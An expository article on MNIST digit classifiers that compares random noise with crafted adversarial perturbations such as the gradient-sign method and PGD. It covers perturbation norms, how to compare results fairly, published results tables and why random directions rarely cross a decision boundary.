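# Random noise, random strokes and crafted perturbations on MNIST digit classifiers

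## The digits, the classifier and the size of a change

MNIST is a public collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Machine learning researchers have used it since the mid-1990s to train and compare programs that recognise digits. Such a program, called a classifier, takes an image and returns one of the ten digits. A good classifier is right on about 99 test images in 100, but a small change to an image can still change its answer.

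Random noise changes an image's pixels by amounts drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A random stroke is a line or curve whose position and shape are also random. Neither depends on the classifier. A crafted perturbation is a change that someone computes or searches for to make a particular classifier answer wrongly, and much of the literature calls the altered image an adversarial example. "Perturbation" by itself means the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original, whatever its source.

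### The images

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges built MNIST from two batches of handwritten digits collected by NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees wrote one batch, and 500 high-school students wrote the other, which is considerably harder to read. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the processing in *Cold Case*. The NIST scans were 128 by 128 pixels, with each pixel either ink or paper. The makers of MNIST shrank every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box, which left intermediate greys along the edges of the strokes, and then placed the digit's centre of gravity at the centre of a 28-by-28 frame. Each image therefore has 784 pixels, many of them blank. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most papers on perturbations divide by 255, so that 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink.

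MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Its makers had prepared 60,000 test images too, but they distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them. Researchers had been choosing their best models on the same 10,000 images for twenty-five years, so the recovered images provided a check on the published error rates. A variant of LeNet5, a small neural network from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones, so the official set slightly understates a classifier's error rate. Difficulty also varies within the official set. The first 5,001 images come from students and the remaining 4,999 from census employees, whose clean handwriting contributes little to the total error. An experiment that uses only the first thousand images to save time therefore tests on a harder sample than the full set.

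People can recognize essentially all the digits in MNIST, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and the best models miss only a few odd test images.

### Ten scores and a boundary

To a classifier, an image is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, has a weight for every pixel and every digit. To get the score for "4", it multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Computing all ten scores this way takes 7,850 adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the correct digit usually gets the highest score on the training images. A neural network adds layers between the pixels and the scores. Each added layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, commonly one that replaces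 negative values with zero. The last layer then produces the ten scores.

Papers often report probabilities instead of scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual notation: the raw scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$ are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_0} + \dots + e^{z_9}}.$$

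The classifier's answer is the digit with the highest $p_i$. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so this is also the digit with the highest score.

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a 4 a score of 9.1 for "4" and 6.3 for the runner-up, "9". Changing the pixels changes both scores. When the two scores are equal, the image is on the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the answer changes from one digit to another. Any further step in the same direction makes the answer "9". The boundary between two digits is flat for a linear classifier but can curve for a neural network.

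A flip is a change of answer on an image that the classifier previously got right. The boundary distance of an image is the straight-line length of the shortest perturbation that flips it. Computing this distance exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, and as Carlini and Wagner point out, proving a lower bound is much harder. Boundary distances in the literature are therefore mostly upper bounds, which a better method of crafting perturbations can lower.

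### Measuring a perturbation

Write $r_1, \dots, r_{784}$ for the changes to the individual pixels. Four numbers are in common use for the size of the whole:

$$L_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + \dots + r_{784}^2}, \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + \dots + r_{784}^2}{784}} = \frac{L_2}{28},$$

$$L_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad L_0 = \text{the number of pixels with } r_i \neq 0.$$

The L2 size is ordinary Euclidean distance. RMS distortion, the root mean square change per pixel, is the same quantity divided by 28, the square root of 784. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel and L0 counts the pixels that changed at all. The L2 size is never smaller than L∞ and never larger than L∞ times the square root of L0, but within those limits one size does not determine another, as a few made-up perturbations show:

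| Perturbation, before any clipping | L0 | L∞ | L2 | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from blank to full ink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 25 pixels go from blank to full ink | 25 | 1 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.063 | 784 | 0.063 | 1.8 | 0.063 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.3 | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 | 784 | just under 0.3 | about 4.8 | about 0.17 |
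| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 784 | about 0.33 | about 2.8 | about 0.1 |

The figure of 0.063 comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. The paper reports it for crafted perturbations against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Multiplying it by 28 gives an L2 size of about 1.8, roughly the same as changing three pixels from blank to full ink. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the method on a network with the same layout and reports a mean distortion of 0.089 over 900 images, or an L2 size of 2.5 if the formula is the same.

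The units in these papers are easy to misread. Szegedy and colleagues mostly label the RMS distortion "stddev", but one of their formulas divides a perturbation by its L2 size and multiplies it by 0.1. Read literally, that would shrink the perturbation to an L2 size of 0.1, although the surrounding text is about enlarging it. They must have meant an RMS distortion of 0.1, which is an L2 size of 2.8. Carlini and Wagner call the L2 distance "root-mean-square", but their formula doesn't divide by the number of pixels. Yadav and Bottou give a median L2 distance of 8.7 between their reconstructed training digits and the originals, with pixels running from 0 to 255. On the scale from 0 to 1, that distance is 0.034. It should therefore not be compared directly with the median L2 distance of just under 9 that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*,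 which is measured on the 0 to 1 scale from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit.

Gaussian noise changes each pixel by an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero. If the standard deviation is σ, the squared changes average about σ², so the L2 size over 784 pixels is close to 28σ. Szegedy and colleagues used standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, which give L2 sizes of about 2.8, 8.4 and 28. The L2 size varies very little from one noise image to the next because the 784 independent squares average out. At a standard deviation of 0.1, it is nearly always between 2.6 and 3.0.

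These figures hold before clipping. A blank pixel cannot go below 0, so clipping the image to the valid range cancels about half of the changes to blank pixels. For an image containing only zeros and ones, clipping reduces the three L2 sizes to about 2.0, 5.9 and 14. The grey edges of a real digit shift these values slightly. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, found that clipping had little effect on the statistics of their noise, but that noise had the mean and variance of a crafted perturbation's pixels, not a mean of zero. Clipping at 0 removes less of the noise when it mostly adds ink.

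### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing random noise with crafted perturbations requires giving both the same size and stating the norm in which it is measured, because changes that are equal in one norm can differ greatly in another. For example, an attack that moves every pixel by 0.3 and uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 obey the same L∞ limit, but before clipping the attack has an L2 size of 8.4 and the noise only about 4.8. The result can also depend on the size chosen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that a ranking of classifiers at one perturbation size may fail at slightly larger or smaller sizes, and recommends curves over a range of sizes. Another approach is to compare how large each kind of change must be to cause an error. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) does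 this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each image, it compares the smallest successful attack with the smallest random perturbation that caused an error, in several norms.

Images that the classifier gets wrong without noise should be excluded when counting the effects of noise. Otherwise they may be counted as errors caused by the noise or, if the wrong answer stays the same, as evidence of robustness. Not all papers exclude them. Tabacof and Valle discarded misclassified images until they had 125 correct ones. Szegedy and colleagues, in their test of noise on held-out digits, report all errors on the noisy images and list the same networks' error rates without noise, 2.0 to 2.1%, in a separate table. Subtracting one from the other gives only the net change, since noise can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared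 229 trained models on MNIST and six other datasets. They concluded that the code behind *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) had counted misclassified originals in one of its robustness scores, and they corrected this in their own experiments. However, their percentages for random perturbations refer to the correctly classified images, while their percentages for attacks refer to the whole test set, so the two are not directly comparable. This makes a difference of at most one percentage point for an MNIST classifier that is 99% accurate, but more for weaker classifiers.

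The number of random draws per image is easier to overlook, and its effect can be enormous. The flip probability of an image is the chance that one random draw of a given size flips it. (Zhang and colleagues measure the complement, the probability that the answer stays correct.) The flip rate is the share of images in a test set that flip under a stated procedure, and the procedure includes how many draws each image gets. If an image has flip probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent draws flips it is

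$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If 1,000 correctly classified digits each have a flip probability of 0.001, adding noise once to each should produce one flip on average, a flip rate of 0.1%. If the experimenter instead makes 2,000 draws per image and counts an image as flipped when any draw succeeds, the formula gives each image a flip probability of 0.865. About 865 images should then flip, a rate of 86.5%, even though the classifier, images and noise are the same. Now suppose that ten of the digits have a flip probability of 0.1 and the other 990 cannot flip. One draw per image still produces one flip on average, but 2,000 draws produce ten, a flip rate of 1%. A single-draw flip rate therefore does not show how the risk is spread over the images, and a worst-of-many flip rate cannot be interpreted without the number of draws.

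Tabacof and Valle made 100 random draws per image and level of noise, while Carlini and colleagues advise 10,000 or more for testing a defence. Carlini and colleagues also note that if a system fails once in a billion draws, a million draws have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Crafting perturbations tests whether any harmful one exists, however rare, whereas random noise measures the average effect. Neither result can replace the other, and *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) sensibly recommends that evaluators report both.

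Finally, a person must still see the same digit in the altered image. Enough added ink can turn one digit into another, and then a changed answer is not an error. No norm settles this by itself, so someone has to look at the images. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the usual norms matches human perception perfectly. As a rough guide for MNIST, Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read a digit when every pixel may change by up to 0.3, while a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. Before clipping, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 has nearly the same L2 size as the difference between a typical digit and the nearest image of a different digit, but it scatters its changes over the whole image instead of drawing a new digit. Szegedy and colleagues describe their digits with noise of standard deviation 1 as hardly readable.

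### The question

Given a digit that a trained classifier gets right, how likely is a random perturbation of a given size, measured in a stated norm, to make the classifier misread it, and how small can a crafted perturbation be and still do so? If random and crafted perturbations differ in this respect, the explanation must lie in where the decision boundary runs around the digit. The boundary may run the same way around every digit, or it may leave some more exposed to noise. Strokes complicate the comparison because they put all their change into a few connected pixels, as handwriting does. Crafting a perturbation depends on information about the classifier, so it also matters how much information an attacker needs.

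## Random noise and crafted perturbations of the same size

Crafting a perturbation reverses the way a classifier learns. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For an image $x$ whose correct digit is $y$, the usual loss is

$$J(x,y) = -\ln p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct digit. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight, and it can do the same for each pixel. The 784 slopes for the pixels make up the gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x J(x,y)$. An attacker with full access to the classifier, known as white-box access, leaves the weights alone and uses this gradient to change the pixels so that the classifier gets the digit wrong.

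### Searching for the shortest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's answer and $l$ for the wrong digit. The problem is to find the perturbation $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^{784}.$$

The first condition requires the classifier to label the perturbed image as $l$, and the second keeps every pixel value between blank and full ink. Solving the problem for each of the nine wrong digits and keeping the smallest perturbation would give the boundary distance among valid images.

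The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is hard to work with because the answer changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + J(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^{784}.$$

The loss here is for the wrong digit, so reducing it pushes the answer towards $l$, while the term $c\,|r|$ makes long perturbations expensive. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients, and repeated this for different values of $c$. When $c$ is close to zero, length costs almost nothing and the search is free to make a large change. When $c$ is very large, the cheapest choice is no change at all. The best value is therefore the largest $c$ for which the answer still becomes $l$. (The paper asks for the smallest such $c$, which would make sense if $c$ multiplied the loss instead of the length.)

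This procedure finds only an approximate minimum, because a neural network's loss isn't convex (bowl-shaped) and can have separate dips where the search gets stuck. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex.

### One step along the gradient, or many

The search needs many gradient calculations for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needs only one. Write $g_i$ for the slope of the loss at pixel $i$. For small changes,

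$$J(x+r,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + g_1 r_1 + \dots + g_{784}\, r_{784}.$$

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The right-hand side is then largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the fast gradient sign method,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where the sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, gives working code for MNIST. The code ends by clipping the altered image to the range from 0 to 1.

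The method changes a pixel that barely affects the loss as much as the most influential one, because an L∞ limit allows every pixel the same change. A limit on the L2 size instead gives the perturbation $r = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which changes the influential pixels most. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses both versions.

As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the gradient-sign step is exact for a linear classifier that chooses between two classes: no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. In a neural network the slopes change along the way, so a direction that was best at the start may be poor by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking short steps of size α and recalculating the gradient after each one:

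$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\text{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\,x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)},y))\big)\Big).$$

The inner clip is the projection, which brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The outer clip keeps the image valid. Many versions start from a random point within ε of the original image instead of from the image itself.

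The symbols and settings need checking in each paper. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), ε is the size of one step and δ is the overall limit. The number of steps can also keep an attack from reaching its stated limit. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) attacks MNIST classifiers with ten steps of 1/255. Starting from the original image, these steps can move a pixel by at most 0.039, even if the overall limit, ε, is 0.3.

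### A classifier with four pixels

An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Take an image with four pixels, $x = (0.8,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.4)$, and a linear classifier that chooses between "4" and "9". Let $s$ be the score for "4" minus the score for "9":

$$s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 4x_4 + 0.2.$$

For this image $s = 0.9$, so the classifier answers "4", with a softmax probability of 71%. Suppose "4" is correct. The gradient of the loss is then about $(-0.87,\ 0.58,\ -0.29,\ 1.16)$, and its signs are −, +, −, +. With ε = 0.1, the gradient-sign step gives the image $(0.7,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$. Each pixel has moved by only 0.1, but the four effects on $s$ all have the same sign:

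$$-0.3 - 0.2 - 0.1 - 0.4 = -1.0.$$

The new value of $s$ is −0.1, and the answer is now "9".

A random perturbation of the same size moves each pixel up or down by 0.1, independently and with equal probability. It always has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.2, like the crafted perturbation. There are 16 equally likely patterns of signs, and a flip requires $s$ to fall by more than 0.9. Only the pattern −, +, −, + does that, so the flip probability is 1/16. The next best pattern has the wrong sign on the third pixel, the least influential one, and lowers $s$ by 0.8, which leaves the answer at "4". Across all 16 patterns, the average change in $s$ is zero and the root mean square change is 0.55, about half the change from the crafted pattern. With 784 pixels, the effects of the random changes cancel much more completely, for geometric reasons that the next section explains.

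In the same example, which attack makes the smaller change depends on the norm. The shortest perturbation in L2 that reaches the boundary is $(-0.09,\ 0.06,\ -0.03,\ 0.12)$, with a size of 0.164. A gradient-sign step needs ε = 0.09 to reach the boundary, which gives it an L2 size of 0.18. The gradient-sign step is longer in L2, but its largest pixel change, the quantity it is designed to minimize, is 0.09 instead of 0.12.

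### The comparison of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues ran their search against six classifiers and also measured the classifiers' errors under Gaussian noise. Three were linear classifiers trained with different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights (λ = 0.0001, 0.01 or 1). Two were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Both had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a layer of 400 units trained to reconstruct digits. The errors below are on training images.

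| Classifier | Error without noise | Error, noise of 0.1 | Error, noise of 0.3 | Average RMS distortion of crafted perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% | 0.062 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 0.1 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 0.065 |
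| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.086 |

The crafted perturbations in the last column reduced each classifier's accuracy to 0%. For the two fully connected networks, this took average RMS distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 (L2 sizes of about 1.6 and 1.8). Gaussian noise of 0.1 (an L2 size of about 2.8) caused no errors on either network. Noise of 0.3, about five times as large as the average crafted perturbation, caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the images.

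Noise of 0.3 had little effect on the two linear classifiers with stronger weight decay. It raised the error rate from 21.2% to 22.7% for the classifier with λ = 1 and added 1.3 points for the one with λ = 0.01. The linear classifier with the weakest decay was the most accurate of the three without noise, but noise raised its error rate from 6.7% to 15.6%, and it was also the easiest to defeat with crafted perturbations. Weight decay reduced the effect of both kinds of change but made the classifiers considerably less accurate on unaltered digits.

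Two of the linear classifiers even made fewer errors with noise of 0.1 than without it. Differences of this size are more likely to come from sampling than from noise correcting wrong answers. Nearly all the error rates under noise and crafted perturbations are multiples of 1/256, to within rounding, which suggests that Szegedy and colleagues measured them on 256 images and the errors without noise on many more. If so, the difference between 18.3% and 21.2% could easily be due to chance. The two error rates of zero would also be less precise, because finding no errors in 256 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

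Using training images also makes the networks look better, since both had learned to classify all of them correctly. A further experiment in the same paper used test images instead, with three networks each trained on half of the training set. Noise of 0.06 raised their errors from 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.1% to 2.2%, 2.6% and 2.4%, and noise of 0.1 raised them to 2.6%, 2.8% and 2.7%. The crafted perturbations had average RMS distortions between 0.058 and 0.062, and each set produced 100% errors on the network it was made for. In this comparison, the paper's closest at equal size, noise of 0.06 added at most half a percentage point of errors.

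Szegedy and colleagues also tried noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the distortion of the crafted digits they show alongside the noisy ones. They call the noisy digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the classifier may have done better than a person would. However, the 51% comes from a figure caption that doesn't name the classifier.

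### When every pixel may change by a quarter

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient-sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per image, on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images and gave its answers an average probability of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average probability of 97.6%.

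A third type of classifier, the radial basis function network, responded differently. It gives a high score only when the image is close to a stored point, and the score falls in every direction away from that point. A shallow network of this type misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the gradient-sign method, but its confidence was low when it was wrong. The paper notes, however, that such networks generalise poorly.

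The perturbations in these tests are much larger than those of Szegedy and colleagues. A change of 0.25 at every pixel has an L2 size of 7.0 before clipping, about four times the average that the slower search needed against the fully connected networks. It is also easy to see, because patches of the blank background become a quarter of the way to full ink. Inkawhich describes the changes to his digits as starting to become evident at ε = 0.15 and quite evident at 0.3. Adversarial examples are often described as "imperceptible", which fits the small changes to colour photographs much better than the changes to these digits.

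Goodfellow and colleagues defend the size on other grounds, saying that MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel roughly recording ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. In a purely binary image, a change of 0.25 leaves every blank pixel at 0.25 or below and every inked pixel at 0.75 or above, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would restore the original exactly. The perturbation doesn't remove the information that identifies the digit, so there is good reason to count the new answers as errors even though the change is visible. The argument is weaker for the grey edges of real strokes, and it fails once ε reaches 0.5.

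A gradient-sign attack with an ε of 0.25 has an RMS distortion of 0.25 before clipping, which is less than the noise of 0.3 that caused errors of only about 5% in the fully connected networks of 2013. The maxout network was a different model, so the two error rates don't come from a controlled comparison, but they make it unlikely that the gradient-sign method succeeds simply because its perturbations are large.

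### Convolutional networks under noise and attack

None of the MNIST networks discussed so far was convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect a short edge or curve wherever one appears. This design has long been the standard choice for images. Szegedy and colleagues said they had no convolutional results for MNIST yet.

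A thesis by Alexander Robey contains a direct comparison on the same network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes experiments from his 2022 paper with Chamon and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, who copied the design, the MNIST network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Both kinds of perturbation could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The random noise was uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, with 100 draws for each test image, and the crafted perturbations came from PGD. After ordinary training, the network had these accuracies:

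| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.37% |
| Uniform noise within 0.3 | 98.82% |
| PGD within 0.3 | 0.01% |

The noise lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, while the attack lowered it almost to zero. The noise figure is an average over the 100 draws, not a worst-case result. Robey also found that the network classified 96.66% of the digits correctly in at least 99% of the draws.

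The attack and the noise have the same L∞ limit in this experiment, but the attack can have a larger L2 size, 8.4 against about 4.8. The attack may succeed only because of this difference, which lowering its L∞ limit to about 0.17 would remove. Clipping hardly changes this figure, because it reduces the L2 size of both kinds of perturbation by similar proportions. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* reports a mean L2 size of 1.325 after clipping for gradient-sign perturbations that would otherwise measure about 1.76. This is a reduction of a quarter, close to the reduction calculated earlier for noise.

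Robey gives MNIST results for only one perturbation size, so results for smaller perturbations have to come from another network. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the training set and attacked it at a range of sizes. They used the one-step gradient-sign method and a version of PGD with 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start. The table shows their full results and Inkawhich's results for the one-step method on a network with nearly the same layout.

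| Limit ε | Largest possible L2 size | Accuracy, one step (Inkawhich) | Accuracy, one step (Hummel and colleagues) | Accuracy, 20-step PGD (Hummel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.73% | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | – | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 96.30% | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 90.59% | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 77.93% | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 5.6 | 55.79% | 27.89% | 6.02% |
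| 0.25 | 7.0 | 32.54% | – | – |
| 0.30 | 8.4 | 16.54% | 1.72% | 0.41% |

The 20-step attack reduces accuracy to 32.47% at a limit of 0.15 and to 6.02% at 0.20. An attack no longer than Robey's noise would have a limit between these two and would still make the network misclassify more than two-thirds of the digits. Length alone could explain Robey's result only if his network withstood such an attack almost perfectly and then failed completely at 0.3. This is very unlikely, so the direction of the perturbation must account for most of the difference.

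PGD lowered accuracy more than random noise did, even with a much smaller limit. With a limit of 0.05, PGD lowered the accuracy of the network in *Evasion Attacks* by 4.7 percentage points. Noise with a limit of 0.3 lowered the accuracy of Robey's network by 0.55 points.

In the table, one step does almost as well as twenty at 0.02, because the slopes have hardly changed over so short a distance, but at 0.15 the gap is nearly 28 points. The lower rows may still underestimate PGD, since twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, which isn't always enough to cross the permitted range when ε is 0.15 or more. When Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at 0.15 with five different random starts, the accuracy varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%. Rounding the attacked images to 16 grey levels before classifying them raised the accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%, but the levels are too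 close together to remove a change of 0.15.

The two networks' accuracies differ by a tenth of a percentage point on unaltered digits, but a one-step attack with ε = 0.3 reduces one network's accuracy to 16.54% and the other's to 1.72%. One network's curve therefore can't represent all convolutional networks, even those with a similar layout.

These networks are also less fragile than the results from 2013 might suggest. By interpolation, half of the digits withstand the 20-step attack up to a limit of about 0.13, or an L2 size of up to 3.6. The fully connected networks of 2013 failed at an average L2 size of less than 2. The networks may account for part of this difference, but the attacks also contribute to it. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 size, which lets the search concentrate on the most influential pixels, whereas an L∞ limit gives no advantage to leaving the least influential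 pixels unchanged.

Nevertheless, ordinary training consistently produces networks that fail almost completely under a strong attack. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a convolutional network with 99.36% accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits and 0.29% under PGD with 50 steps. Both figures are averages over three training runs and varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

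### A contrary result, and noise on other images

The measurements in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) appear to contradict this. John and Behmanush took three large networks already trained to classify photographs and trained them further on MNIST, where all three reached at least 99.49% accuracy on unaltered digits. They then applied Gaussian noise, the gradient-sign method and PGD, with ε between 0.001 and 0.5, and reported the lowest and highest accuracy for each. The accuracy of one network, DenseNet, ranged from 24.68% to 76.34% under noise and from 21.23% to 69.23% under PGD, so on these figures noise did nearly as much damage as the attack.

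There are good reasons to doubt this result. The paper gives only the two ends of each range, so it doesn't compare noise and attack at the same size. The highest accuracies are also implausibly low. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring grey levels in the MNIST files, and noise that weak should barely change an accuracy of 99.66%. The best result was 76.34%, which suggests that something else in the procedure was lowering the accuracy. The accuracy of MobileNet, another of the three networks, fell as low as 10.22% under the one-step method but only to 69.62% under PGD, which is normally the stronger attack. Its accuracy under noise stayed between 90.13% and 92.25%, which agrees with the usual pattern.

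The gap between noise and attack also appears on images other than clean black-and-white digits. Robey repeated his comparison on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified 94.44% of unaltered images, 94.28% of noisy ones and 2.72% of attacked ones.

The amount of noise a network can tolerate depends on the images. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise of increasing size. Of the images it had classified correctly, it still got 97.64% right with noise of 0.03, 76.19% with 0.08, 61.65% with 0.1 and 47.07% with 0.12. PGD with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) reduced its accuracy to zero, so at that size the contrast between random and crafted perturbations is as stark as on MNIST. But with noise of 0.12 the network misclassified more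 than half of these images, while noise two and a half times as large hardly affected Robey's MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues chose noise limits of 0.3 to 0.45 for their MNIST tests because, they argue, the easier task requires larger perturbations, especially random ones.

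## Why a random direction usually misses the boundary

A perturbation changes the predicted digit only if it moves the image across the decision boundary, but a random perturbation moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary. This effect is easiest to calculate for a flat boundary, such as that of a linear classifier. Measurements on networks then show how well the flat case applies to them.

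### A flat boundary

Suppose that a classifier correctly reads an image as "4" and that the only boundary nearby is flat, with "9" on the other side. Write $\ell$ for the boundary distance and $u$ for the direction that leads straight to the boundary, scaled so that $u_1^2 + \dots + u_{784}^2 = 1$. A perturbation $r$ moves the image towards the boundary by

$$u \cdot r = u_1 r_1 + \dots + u_{784}\, r_{784},$$

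and the answer flips if this sum exceeds $\ell$. The rest of the perturbation moves the image parallel to the boundary, which cannot change the answer.

A crafted perturbation along $u$ wastes nothing, so an L2 size of $\ell$ is enough. With Gaussian noise, each $r_i$ is an independent draw with variance σ², and the sum has variance

$$\sigma^2 (u_1^2 + \dots + u_{784}^2) = \sigma^2.$$

The movement towards the boundary therefore follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the direction $u$ and however many pixels the image has. The noise as a whole has an L2 size of about 28σ, so typically only about a twenty-eighth of its length counts. The flip probability is

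$$p = \Phi(-\ell/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below $z$.

| L2 size of the noise, in boundary distances | $\ell/\sigma$ | Flip probability of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 5 | 5.6 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.26% |
| 28 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 39% |

The probability of crossing the boundary never exceeds 50%, because half of all draws move the image away from it. In a space with 784 dimensions, 95% of random directions are between 86 and 94 degrees from $u$.

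The argument also works for non-Gaussian noise, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to a bell curve as long as a few pixels don't dominate $u$. For uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3, σ is the standard deviation of a single pixel's change, about 0.17.

Clipping changes the result because the clipped noise no longer averages zero. On an image of only zeros and ones, clipped Gaussian noise makes the background greyer and the ink fainter by an average of 0.4σ per pixel. This loss of contrast has an L2 norm of about 11σ. The random part of the movement towards the boundary shrinks to 0.58σ, but if the loss of contrast has even a small component along $u$, it shifts every noisy copy of the image the same way.

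Results from the 2013 networks show that the flat calculation cannot simply use an average distance. For the network with two layers of 200 units, crafted perturbations had an average L2 size of about 1.8. Noise of 0.3 should flip the classification of a digit at that distance less than once in a billion draws, yet it caused errors on 4.3% of the images. Some digits could be much closer to the boundary than the average, and those would account for most of the errors.

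### Small changes that agree and small changes that cancel

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes the matching argument for a limit on each pixel instead of on the total length. Take a linear score with $n$ weights whose average magnitude is $a$. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\, a\, n.$$

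As the number of pixels grows, the change in the score grows in proportion, but the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. The paper compares this to accidental steganography, in which a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

If the pixels instead move up or down by ε at random, their effects on the score average zero, as the paper points out when it discusses noise in training. The zero average alone would not protect an image, since it holds even for an image with one pixel. What matters is how far a typical draw strays from zero. Independent effects add up by their squares, so the root mean square change is

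$$\varepsilon \sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}.$$

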